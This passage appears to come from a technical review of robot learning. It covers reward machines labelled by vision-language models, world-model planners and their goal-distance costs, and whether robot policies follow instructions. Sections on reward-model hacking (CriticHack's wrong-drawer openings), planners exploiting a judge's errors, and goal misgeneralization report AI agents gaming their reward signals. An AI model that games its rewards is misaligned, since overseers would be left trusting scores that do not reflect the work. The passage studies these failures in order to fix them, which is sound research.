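| All six objects, in colour order | 0 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| Three colours in order, no triangles | 15 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| **Robot arm** | | | | |
| Open drawer and window | 73 | 59 | 98 | 98 |
| Close and lock both | 10 | 16 | 53 | 97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 6 | 84 | 87 | 86 |
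| Put cube in drawer, open window | 2 | 53 | 73 | 72 |
| **First-person room** | | | | |
| Three boxes in order | 21 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| All six objects, in colour order | 25 | 71 | 74 | 74 |
| Three balls in order, no boxes | 18 | 55 | 56 | 58 |
| Ball, box, ball | 44 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

*Completed rounds as a share of those completed with true labels.

The full belief did about as well as true labels in 11 of the 12 tasks, and this is good evidence for the supporters' view. RM-VLM's large lead over its rivals mainly shows the value of splitting a task into parts and remembering which are done. RM-VLM also had help that its rivals lacked, since experts wrote the machines and propositions for these runs, and the error rates came from recordings with correct labels. On the robot arm, the naive tracker used machines without the extra physical states, so the gap between it and the full belief reflects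 the combined effect of both remedies.

Accuracy varied widely between propositions. In the grid world, Gemma's labels were 99.6% correct. On the robot arm, they were 99% correct for "cube in drawer", 75% for "drawer open" and 59% for "window fully open". The window was fully open in 36% of frames, so always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time. The agent still opened the drawer and window in 98% of trials, probably because the labels for the locks were reliable and the policy's own observations included the window.

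The one clear failure is the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, which is also the only task that depends on detecting that they are closed. With a different learning algorithm and the same labels, success on this task rose from 53% to 92%, so bad labels don't fully explain the failure. However, success with that algorithm fell to 61% and 47% on the two tasks with the cube.

Parac and Ardon separately checked whether Gemma could write the reward machines. It wrote ten for each of the 12 tasks, using propositions it had also chosen, and 114 of the 120 were equivalent to the expert's. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions that could apply at once. With the expert's propositions, all 120 were correct when Gemma wrote a separate small machine for each independent part of the task. When it had to write one machine for the whole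 task, it failed every time on three of the robot-arm tasks.

### Added label noise

The labels in the grid world were too accurate to test the trackers, so Parac and Ardon flipped each correct label with a fixed probability and trained new agents. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Labels flipped | Colour order: naive | Colour order: independent updating | Colour order: full belief | No triangles: naive | No triangles: independent updating | No triangles: full belief |
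|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98 | 91 | 99 | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| 0.5% | 84 | 74 | 91 | 82 | 80 | 90 |
| 2% | 55 | 0 | 79 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| 5% | 16 | 0 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 79 |

Small labelling errors accumulated. With naive tracking, flipping 0.5% of the labels put the machine in the wrong state in 15% of attempts at the colour-order task, and flipping 5% did so in 75%. Tracking the full belief roughly halved the damage in most cases, but a 2% error rate still lowered performance by 20 percentage points on the harder task. Independent updating failed completely on that task, so a poor estimate of uncertainty can be worse than having no estimate.

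The correction also depends on knowing the error rate. Setting the tracker's error rate to half the true value hardly changed the colour-order results. Setting it to twice the true value reduced success by 2 points when 2% of labels were flipped, and to zero when 5% were. The flips were all independent, as the belief formula assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method copes with an error that lasts for many frames.

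### Learning labels from a few examples

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, train the labelling function on a small set of labelled recordings instead of relying on a VLM. Their system works in four steps:

1. A network learns to detect each proposition from the recordings.
2. A second network learns to estimate, for each proposition, how close the agent is to making it true and how close it is to making it false.
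3. For a new reward machine, a program combines these estimates. It takes the lowest for "and" and the highest for "or", which shows how close the agent is to the machine's next transition.
4. The agent practises the new task with rewards that it calculates from its own labels.

The recordings don't have to show the new task. In a simulation with two drawers and three boxes, the researchers made 350 recordings by steering a robot arm by hand. None involved deliberately handling more than one box, but the agent still learned to pick up all three in a given order. It held up a red box for 1,538 steps on average, compared with 736 in the best recording. In a grid world, the agent learned from 5,000 recordings of random movement and succeeded in at least 94% of attempts at three new tasks. Networks that learned to link whole tasks to behaviour or rewards scored close to zero or below on nearly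 everything, even when the researchers trained them specifically for the test tasks.

The weakest result was 61% on finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer. Without the estimates from step 3, the agent failed at every robot-arm task. But the estimates can mislead the agent, because the lower of two values may be high even when the two conditions can't both be true. For example, if a cup is close to both the tap and the shelf, "under the tap and on the shelf" looks nearly achieved.

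These results are stronger evidence that the system can recombine propositions than that it can recognise them. The robot-arm agent received the positions of objects as numbers, and the grid world's "images" were arrays that directly recorded each cell's colour and shape. The system also treats its own labels as correct and doesn't represent uncertainty about them, so it can't account for labelling mistakes. In the grid world, Parac and Ardon found that agents with VLM labels eventually did as well as agents trained with this method on correct labels. The labelled recordings may therefore be unnecessary where a VLM's labels are reliable.

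### Labels on imagined states

A planner with a world model also needs labels for states that haven't happened. A network trained on embeddings of camera images may mislabel predicted embeddings, whose differences from real ones can grow with each predicted step.

Labelling errors do more harm when a planner searches for high-scoring plans. Suppose it samples 300 plans, none of which rinses the cup, and the labelling network has a 1% chance of wrongly labelling each one *rinsed*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A plan with a false label goes to the top of the ranking, and the cross-entropy method then samples more plans like it.

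A false label in an imagined future does less lasting harm than one on a camera image. The planner discards its predictions after each action, but the real reward machine advances only on camera images, and any error in its state persists. The robot could still waste a long time if the same false label recurred in every planning cycle.

The experiments with RM-VLM, Ground-Compose-Reinforce and the earlier trackers used observations from simulators, not predicted states or real cameras. In the most direct test on imagined states, by Waldner and colleagues, most of the planner's rule violations disappeared when it received the cube's true position instead of the predicted one. The comparison doesn't show whether the world model made poor predictions or the labelling networks mislabelled accurate ones.

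A developer could separate these causes by carrying out a plan and labelling each moment twice, once from the embedding of the real image and once from the embedding the world model predicted for it. Errors in the labels from real images come from the labelling network alone. Additional errors in the labels from predicted embeddings come from prediction or from the network's unfamiliarity with such embeddings. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the developer could also train the network on predicted embeddings, using labels of what actually happened.

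### Settling the question for one kitchen

The useful number for settling the dispute is the share of chores in which the machine's state is wrong when it matters, such as when the cup reaches the shelf. Accuracy per frame isn't enough, because the same 1% error rate can ruin 63% of chores or 1% of them, depending on how correlated the errors are. To measure the share, the owner or manufacturer could record the robot doing the chore in that kitchen, have a person mark when each proposition was true, run the machine once on the person's labels and once on the network's, and compare its states. The result includes the effect of correlated errors, so nobody has to model them.

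The robot should choose its own actions in these recordings, since random movement would rarely expose an error that the robot has learned to exploit, such as the one the agent exploited by reversing through red lights. The recordings should also include failures, such as the robot holding a cup beside the water instead of under it. Calibration like that in Embedding Temporal Logic can limit missed detections, but false detections still need to be counted.

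If the two runs agree at the critical moment in 300 chores out of 300, the owner can be 95% confident that the machine goes wrong in fewer than 1% of chores, provided future chores resemble the recorded ones. That error rate may be good enough for a dirty cup but not for broken glass on the floor. A VLM that judges the whole chore could be tested on the same recordings (see "Whether agents pursue the words and formulas they are given"), and if it made fewer mistakes than the machine, the critics would be right about that kitchen.

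## Whether planners pursue the goal image they are given

A planner that minimises the distance to a goal embedding pursues its goal image faithfully only if a smaller distance means the robot is closer to finishing. When such a planner fails, the world model may have predicted the wrong outcome, or the distance measure may have ranked a correct prediction wrongly. Researchers can separate these causes by replacing only the distance measure, or by replacing only the world model with a simulator that predicts perfectly. They can also skip planning and check whether the distance is smaller for real images taken when the robot is closer to finishing.

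### A distance that flattens and then reverses

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel in TwoRoom, a simulated arena where a dot must go through a door to reach the other room. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 time steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away.

Prediction was not the main problem. Singh ran the world model on recorded actions and compared its predictions with the embeddings of the real images. The planner plans at most 25 steps ahead, and even after 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

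The cost was much worse. Singh took pairs of positions and compared the true distance between them with the distance between their embeddings.

| True distance (arena units) | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The embedding distance hardly changes once the dot is more than about 80 units from the goal, and beyond about 120 units it starts to fall. A planner that minimizes embedding distance can therefore lower it by moving the dot further from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the dot finished further from the goal than it had started.

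The embedding does contain the dot's position. A linear formula predicted the position from the embedding with an average error of 1.7 units and explained 99% of its variation. Singh suggests that the distance adds up differences in all 192 numbers of the embedding, many of which are unrelated to position.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in a LeWorldModel that the team trained itself. In every failed trial, the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal where the cost was lower than in the surrounding area. The team attributes this to the embeddings lying near a curved surface. The usual cost measures straight-line distance, which can be short even when the distance along the surface is long, as it is between the ends of a strip of paper bent into a U. The team instead linked each recorded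 embedding to its nearest neighbours and used the length of the shortest path through these links as the cost. Success on goals 75 steps away rose from 27% to 95%. The new cost also did better when a simulator replaced the learned predictor, so it wasn't just compensating for bad predictions.

### Proximity and reachability

Singh tried two other costs without changing the encoder or the predictor. One was the distance between positions read from the embeddings. The other came from a small network that estimates how many time steps separate two images. The network learned this from the order of frames in recordings, without position labels.

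To see how the wall affects each cost, Singh compared pairs of positions equally far apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall.

| Cost | Change in cost when the wall is in between | Success on goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between positions | 0% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | +24% | 98% |

The position cost tracks distance in space better than the estimated steps do, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.82. But a dot just behind the wall is close to the goal and still has a long way to travel. The planner needs a measure of reachability, meaning how long the journey takes. Sommer and Schilling reached a similar conclusion in the same arena with goals 25 steps away. Once they supplied a learned estimate of the remaining journey, most of their planners succeeded nearly every time, despite using very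 different search methods.

The repair worked less well on the released LeWorldModel weights. Planning with the original cost reached 14% of the distant goals, compared with 70% for the position cost and only 34% for the estimated number of steps. The step-estimating network had learned from embeddings of real images, but during planning it receives predicted ones. This raised its error by 3% with Singh's own model and by 74% with the released weights, whose predictions are less accurate. Singh then trained the network on predicted embeddings as well, which reduced the increase to 11%. The 34% is the result after that correction. Prediction errors therefore still matter, and a learned cost can be more sensitive to them than a linear formula.

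These results come from one flat arena with a single wall, using 50 trials per test and one training run per model. Singh also says that models with more accurate predictions were worse at reaching distant goals, but the figures don't show a consistent pattern. The most accurate model reached 26% of the goals, a less accurate one 14%, and the least accurate 80%.

### Ranking accuracy in other environments

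Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, tested embedding distance to the goal in five environments. They linked recorded frames into a graph in which one hop is roughly five time steps of movement. For a frame a given number of hops from the goal, they picked two neighbouring frames, one truly closer to the goal than the other, and checked whether the closer one had the smaller embedding distance. Random guessing would be right half the time.

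| Environment | Correct at 1 hop | Correct at 6 hops | LeWorldModel's success on distant goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized maze | 99% | 59% | 13% (200 steps) |
| TwoRoom | 99% | 50% | 31% (75 steps) |
| Two-jointed arm | 100% | 56% | 60% (150 steps) |
| T-shaped block | 91% | 74% | 5% (150 steps) |
| Cube | 99% | 77% | 19% (150 steps) |

In the maze and in TwoRoom, the cost barely indicates which way to move when the agent is six hops from the goal. The same was true of five other image representations, including DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and raw pixels. Longer training barely helped. In a larger maze, going from one to ten passes through the data raised accuracy at six hops from 55% to 57%.

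A rough calculation shows why this keeps the agent from reaching distant goals. In the medium-sized maze, these goals are typically 34 hops away, and the planner gets 16 decisions that each move the agent about 5 hops. If a share $p$ of the decisions end closer to the goal and the rest end further away, the expected progress is $16 \times 5 \times (2p - 1)$ hops. To cover 34 hops, $p$ must be at least 0.71. Only 48% of LeWorldModel's decisions ended closer to the goal, so the agent wandered without making progress towards it.

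### The arm outweighs the object

The cost still ranks frames fairly well at six hops for the block and the cube, so they need another explanation. In the block task, the cost ranks frames well mostly because it tracks the pusher. When Sakib and colleagues checked only whether the block was closer to its target, the cost was right 54% of the time.

They measured this imbalance in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, using a published planner built on DINOv2. Starting from the goal scene, they moved only the robot's hand by 5 cm, or moved only the object until it just missed its target. In all nine object tasks, moving the hand raised the planner's cost 2.6 to 14 times as much as moving the object. The planner can therefore assign a lower cost to an unfinished task with the arm in the right place than to a finished task with the arm slightly out of place. The features do contain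 the object's location, since a linear formula could recover it to within the tolerance for success.

To rule out prediction errors, Sakib and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator. The planner still failed all 72 trials on six object tasks. It succeeded on two control tasks, closing a drawer (100% of trials) and reaching past a wall (96%), so the search was working.

They then changed only the goal, replacing the final image with a frame from 20 steps ahead in a demonstration, and the planner succeeded in 65 of the 72 trials. The cost function still gave most weight to the arm, but an arm that copies a recorded push also moves the object. The demonstration came from the same trial, and a robot in use wouldn't have such a recording, so this result is an upper limit on what nearby targets can achieve.

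### Targets beyond the predicted future

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, removed the images as well. Their planner used the simulator to predict five steps ahead and minimized the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. Across 16 Meta-World tasks, it succeeded in 92% of trials when the targets were five steps ahead on an expert's route and 41% when they were 20 steps ahead. A learned world model with an embedding distance did about as well at 20 steps (40%). A learned predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but could not guide the planner any further.

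The trouble is that many tasks require a detour, such as fetching an object before carrying it to its place, and a planner that looks only a few steps ahead sees the distance grow. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, prove that this can stop a planner completely, even with perfect predictions and a perfect search. Their agent moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards the goal at $s = 2$. Each action increases $s$ by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. The cost is the squared distance to the goal:

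$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

| $s$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D(s)$ | 15.3 | 18 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

From $s = -1.5$, every move the planner can consider raises the cost, so the best plan is always to stand still. The agent would have to look 17 actions ahead to find a point with a lower cost than the start, or be given a series of nearby targets along the curve.

Alrasheed and colleagues tried both remedies with their learned model. When the planner aimed at an image of the completed task, looking 30 steps ahead instead of five raised the success rate from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Aiming instead at subgoals from an expert's demonstration, still five steps ahead, raised it to 76%. They had no way to produce such subgoals without the expert.

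Their evidence from real robots comes only from recordings. V-JEPA 2-AC, trained on data from a different robot, ranked the recorded actions above random ones when the target was one step ahead, but did little better than chance when it was ten steps ahead.

### Nearby targets from recordings

Anchored Planning, a method from Liu and colleagues, takes its targets from the world model's training data. It finds a recorded stretch that starts like the current image and ends like the goal image, then aims for the frame five steps into that stretch. On four tasks with goals 100 to 150 steps away, this raised the average success rate from 9% to 60% for a planner that looked five steps ahead. LeWorldModel's own planner, which looks 25 steps ahead, reached 27%. On every task, two rounds of search by the cross-entropy method with a nearby target beat 30 rounds with the final goal. In the block task,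 all 89 successful runs included a detour, and 100 of the 125 failures with the final goal ended with the robot barely moving.

Anchored Planning needs the number of steps to the goal. When Sakib and colleagues gave it a number that was wrong by a factor of two to three, its success rate in the medium-sized maze fell from 80% to 11%. It also needs a single recording that covers the whole route.

Sakib and colleagues' own method, Graph Anchors, avoids both requirements by joining pieces of different recordings. It finds the shortest path to the goal through their graph of frames and aims for a frame a few hops ahead. In the maze, this raised success on distant goals from 13% to 85%. In the block task, success was only 30% at first, because the path often jumped between recordings in which the block was in different places, and no push connected them. Success rose to 71% after the researchers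 counted such jumps as longer and moved the target closer. The cube task remained difficult, with 39% success, partly because the robot often failed to touch the cube.

### Learning a better cost

Singh's step-estimating network is one of several methods that learn a planning objective from timing. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) also keeps the world model fixed and uses the timing of recorded frames to correct how the planner ranks end states.

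*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) lets the planner collect its own experience. The planner starts near the goal, where the ordinary distance works as a cost. A small network then learns to give later images in a successful run a lower cost than earlier ones, and the planner uses this improved cost to start from further away. In an arena with two rooms, success rose from 54% to 98%. For goals directly behind the wall, it rose from 4 of 23 trials to 22 of 23. The new cost also ranked positions better after the researchers moved the wall and the door. However, the method needs a signal that the agent has reached the goal and starting points spread over the whole space, which are harder to provide when a robot has many joints and objects to handle.

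A learned temporal distance doesn't correct the imbalance between arm and object. Sakib and colleagues tested one called TEMPO on their six object tasks, with the simulator making the predictions, and it failed every trial. Its estimates mostly reflected how long the arm would take to travel.

A cost that measured what the task requires worked better. It used the distance from hand to object before contact, and from object to target afterwards. After two rounds of training this cost on states the planner had visited, the planner succeeded in 68% of trials. But when the learned predictor replaced the simulator, success fell to nearly zero because the predictions were too imprecise about contact. Both the cost and the predictions therefore need to be improved for these tasks.

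Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, changed the world model's training but kept the ordinary distance. In a stacking task, success required the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal position, but the position read from LeWorldModel's embedding was typically off by 3.2 cm. They added a training term that rewards embeddings from which a linear formula can compute the quantities used in the success test. With the hand's position as a training target, the error fell to 0.14 cm. But training on the hand alone didn't improve stacking, and training on both hand and object raised success only from 30% to 35%. Better information in the embedding helps little if the distance gives it too little weight.

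### Likelihood in place of distance

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) object in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that planners using a distance compare the goal with a single predicted future, even when an action could have several outcomes. Suppose an embedding is a single number and the goal is 10. Plan A leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability, and plan B always leads to 6. The average outcome of A is 5, so its squared distance from the goal is 25, while B's is 16. The planner picks B, although only A can reach the goal.

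Their system, S-JEPA, estimates how likely the goal is under each plan. During training, the predictor receives the embedding of a future image with random noise added, and learns to restore it from the preceding images and actions. During planning, it receives a noisy version of the goal embedding instead. The cost of an action sequence $a$ for a goal $g$ is the error in restoring the goal:

$$E(a \mid g) = \sum_{\tau} \lambda_\tau\, \mathbb{E}\, \lVert f(g_\tau, \tau \mid c, a) - g \rVert^2$$

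Here $g_\tau$ is the goal with noise level $\tau$, $f$ is the predictor, $c$ is the recent past, and $\lambda_\tau$ is a weight. The average is over random draws of the noise. If the plan can lead to the goal, the predictor can restore the goal well. At the highest noise level, nothing of the goal is left, so the predictor can only return the average future, and the cost becomes the ordinary squared distance.

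Hu and colleagues tested this with a wall that had two identical-looking doors, one of them shut. S-JEPA reached the goal in 86% of 50 trials, compared with 38% for DINO-WM's planner. When the same door was always open, the likelihood had no advantage over the distance with the same predictor. On a real robot arm with goal images, S-JEPA completed 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for a distance-based planner.

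Using likelihood as the planning cost doesn't extend the planner's range beyond the futures its predictor was trained on. When a predictor had trained on futures up to half a second ahead, its cost ranked a demonstrated action no better than chance for a goal two seconds away. Training on futures up to two seconds ahead fixed this.

### Faults of the picture and faults of the distance

The flattening and reversal in TwoRoom come from the distance measure, since Singh's planner received the same goal images before and after the repair, and its success rose from 26% to 98%. Detours can also be difficult without goal images, as they were for Alrasheed and colleagues' planner, which received exact target positions. A signal temporal logic formula that measures the cup's straight-line distance from the shelf could likewise leave a robot stuck behind a counter.

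The cost gives the arm too much weight partly because of the goal image. A better cost could give more weight to the object, whose location is in the features. But the arm's pose sometimes matters too, as it did in Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, and the image doesn't show whether it does. Someone has to supply that information separately, as Sakib and colleagues did when they built their cost from the distances between hand, object and target.

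A goal image can also show a different scene from the one the planner faces. Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner an image of the completed task from another trial, in which the objects could be in different places. When the planner looked 30 steps ahead, its success rate was 32%, compared with 52% when the image came from the same trial.

On the real arm, Hu and colleagues' planner completed 94 of 100 trials with typed instructions and 85 with goal images. In 1,011 simulated trials, its best version completed 63% with instructions and 57% with images. Given an instruction, the system generates a goal embedding that, according to its model, can be reached from the current scene. Hu and colleagues argue that a photograph, by contrast, specifies details that the planner can't reproduce in the time it has.

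## Whether agents pursue the words and formulas they are given

An agent given a sentence or formula can fail at the intended task in four ways. It may ignore the statement and act on cues from the scene instead. It may rely on a judge of success, such as a vision-language model (VLM), that is wrong about the outcome. It may have learned a different goal that happened to fit its training data. Or it may satisfy the statement exactly, but in a way its writer didn't want. A robot that shelves the wrong cup could have done so for any of these reasons, so researchers have to change one thing at a time to find the cause.

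### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Most tests of whether agents ignore instructions use vision-language-action models (VLAs) and LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so a policy can often infer the task from the scene alone.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with nonsense such as "xxx". The robot arm still made nearly the same movement and fetched the salad dressing. When they removed the bottle and kept the instruction, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

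*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reworded the instructions for ten policies. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction in one test and, in another, asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The table combines their results, in percent.

| Policy | Original instruction | Reworded | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
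|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | not tested | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the best evidence that the policies ignored the instruction. Lack of skill could explain why a policy failed a new task, since some involved unfamiliar objects, but not why it carried out the old task instead. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one group of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

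Rewording the instructions is a weak test by comparison, because a policy that ignores them can also pass. OpenVLA-OFT looks the most robust to new wording, but it also depends least on having an instruction. Unless newer policies also pass a test with new tasks, the same doubt applies to them, including *APT* (2026), which scores 77.6% on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus.

The policies can use language when their training requires it. In one part of LIBERO, every task takes place in the same scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. Without instructions, success there fell to between 3% and 10%. Fang and colleagues also found a partial remedy that leaves the VLA unchanged. They compute the action with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

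$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Any $\omega$ above 1 gives the instruction more influence. When a separately trained policy supplied the actions without an instruction, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

A planner that computes its cost from the instruction can't fall back on a memorised movement in this way, which may partly explain why the Grounded World Model did much better than VLAs on WISER. It can still ignore a word that barely changes the instruction's embedding. Swapping the instruction and checking whether the ranking of plans changes would reveal this.

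### Judges that give full marks to failures

Many systems rely on a VLM to decide whether a robot has done what the instruction says. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on 2,831 real-robot episodes. Each model received a video and the task, and scored the episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People had checked the correct scores used for comparison.

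| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B, trained for this job | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 |

These general-purpose models date from 2025, and current ones may do better. Accuracy also varied with the robot and the scene. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 0.37 on one set of recordings and 1.79 on another.

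Some of the mistakes were basic. In one episode, the robot had to pull out a drawer but slumped to the right of the handle, and the drawer stayed closed. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, scored the episode 5 out of 5. When Lee and colleagues prompted the model to describe the video, its description had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. The model scored another episode 2, although the drawer opened. It also gave a 5 to an episode in which the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

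Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with rewards from different judges and ran 20 trials per task.

| Source of rewards | Put the monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

A better reward model improved the robot here, but one with good overall accuracy can still train a policy to make a specific mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from a model called Robometer. Robometer ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, little better than chance.

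Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, which someone monitoring only the success rate would have missed. With the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. On a real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer.

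Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Most early attempts achieved nothing and scored close to zero, so opening any drawer, even the wrong one, raised the score. To fix this, they re-render the video with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. The wrong drawer then appears in its starting position, so opening it further no longer raises the score. Training with these scores did not clearly increase wrong-drawer failures.

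### Why searching harder can make plans worse

A planner can exploit a judge's mistakes without any training. Suppose every plan it samples leaves the cup dirty and deserves a score of 0.5, and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge is right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which here is the one the judge overrates most.

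| Plans sampled | Average score of the winner | What the winner deserves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 9,000 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

A plan that cleaned the cup and was correctly scored 0.8 would usually beat the best of ten dirty-cup plans, score about the same as the best of 300, and usually lose to the best of 9,000. *SAFER* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, calls this the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the overestimate as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ for $N$ plans with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. This formula gives slightly higher values than those in the table.

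Testing the judge or the world model on ordinary recordings may not reveal the problem. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a low average prediction error does not limit the error for the chosen plan, because the planner may choose actions unlike any in the test data.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect with judges trained on people's preferences between pairs of video clips. Their planner used a perfect simulator, so any loss of performance came from the judge or the search. It started from a policy that already opened a drawer in 10 of 10 runs. With a judge trained on 300 human comparisons, a gentle search, which averages many sampled plans almost equally, opened the drawer in 20 of 20 runs. A hard search, which gives nearly all the weight to the top-scoring plans, opened it in 0 of 20 because the arm pulled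 about 10 cm short of the handle.

This judge had agreed with 97% of the held-out human comparisons. Its weakness seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the person couldn't rank. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the researchers supplied the right order for all 300 pairs, but never when they used only the pairs that the person could rank.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a judge's errors can cost. If the planner selects the best $k$ of $N$ plans, then compared with the average of all $N$,

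$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{predicted gain} - \sigma\sqrt{N/k - 1}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the judge's errors over those plans. With 256 plans and a spread of 0.1, selecting the single best plan could make the true gain 1.6 lower than predicted. Selecting the best 64 limits the shortfall to 0.17.

One remedy is to have someone rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans, and to search harder only if the judge's rankings mostly match. With rankings from the simulator, this opened the drawer in all 50 runs with the human-trained judge, but only because the check kept the planner from searching at all. When the person who had trained the judge also supplied the rankings, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs, because the person and the judge overlooked the same things. In a window-opening task, though, searching harder improved the results with every judge.

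These judges learned from comparisons, without an instruction, so the numbers may not apply to VLMs. But the same selection happens in any planner that picks the highest-scoring future, including the one in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), where a VLM compares images of the outcomes that a video model predicts.

Errors in the world model can have the same effect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) ran DINO-WM's planner on the wall task without replanning and executed its plan after every round of search. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal image kept shrinking. Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven ended up failing 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six failed at most 8% of such problems.

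Tian and colleagues reduce the damage by training a small network to infer the movement between two successive predicted states. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred movement. This raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 76%.

Jia and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a planner needs more search or better scores. They take an action sequence known to work and score it with the planner's cost function. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it, as happened in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on a block-pushing test. In Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the planner's failing plan nearly always scored at least as well as the working sequence. There, the cost function correctly ranked 94% of pairs of successful and failed outcomes when given real images of them, but only 54% when given predicted images.

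*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found little sign that following the score directly makes gradient-based planners more likely to exploit errors. All its planners overestimated their plans by nearly the same amount.

### Goals that fitted the training data

If the cup were on the left-hand counter in every training episode, "fetch the cup" and "fetch whatever is on the left-hand counter" would earn the same rewards, so no one could tell from the training results which goal the agent had learned. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

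In the standard example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end. In the same year, Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had trained alongside an expert that followed the correct order. When its partner took a wrong order instead, the agent followed the partner and kept losing points. The rewards were correct in both cases, so a better task statement would not have helped.

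In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar fault in robot policies. They tested six VLAs on LIBERO scenes in which the requested object had swapped places with another. Five almost always reached for the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

To find out whether the scene or the instruction had sent the arm to the old place, Zhang and colleagues also kept the scene unchanged and asked for another object. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, ignored the new instruction and went to the location of the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 responded to the instruction but went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, apparently because they had learned to treat "butter" as the name of a location.

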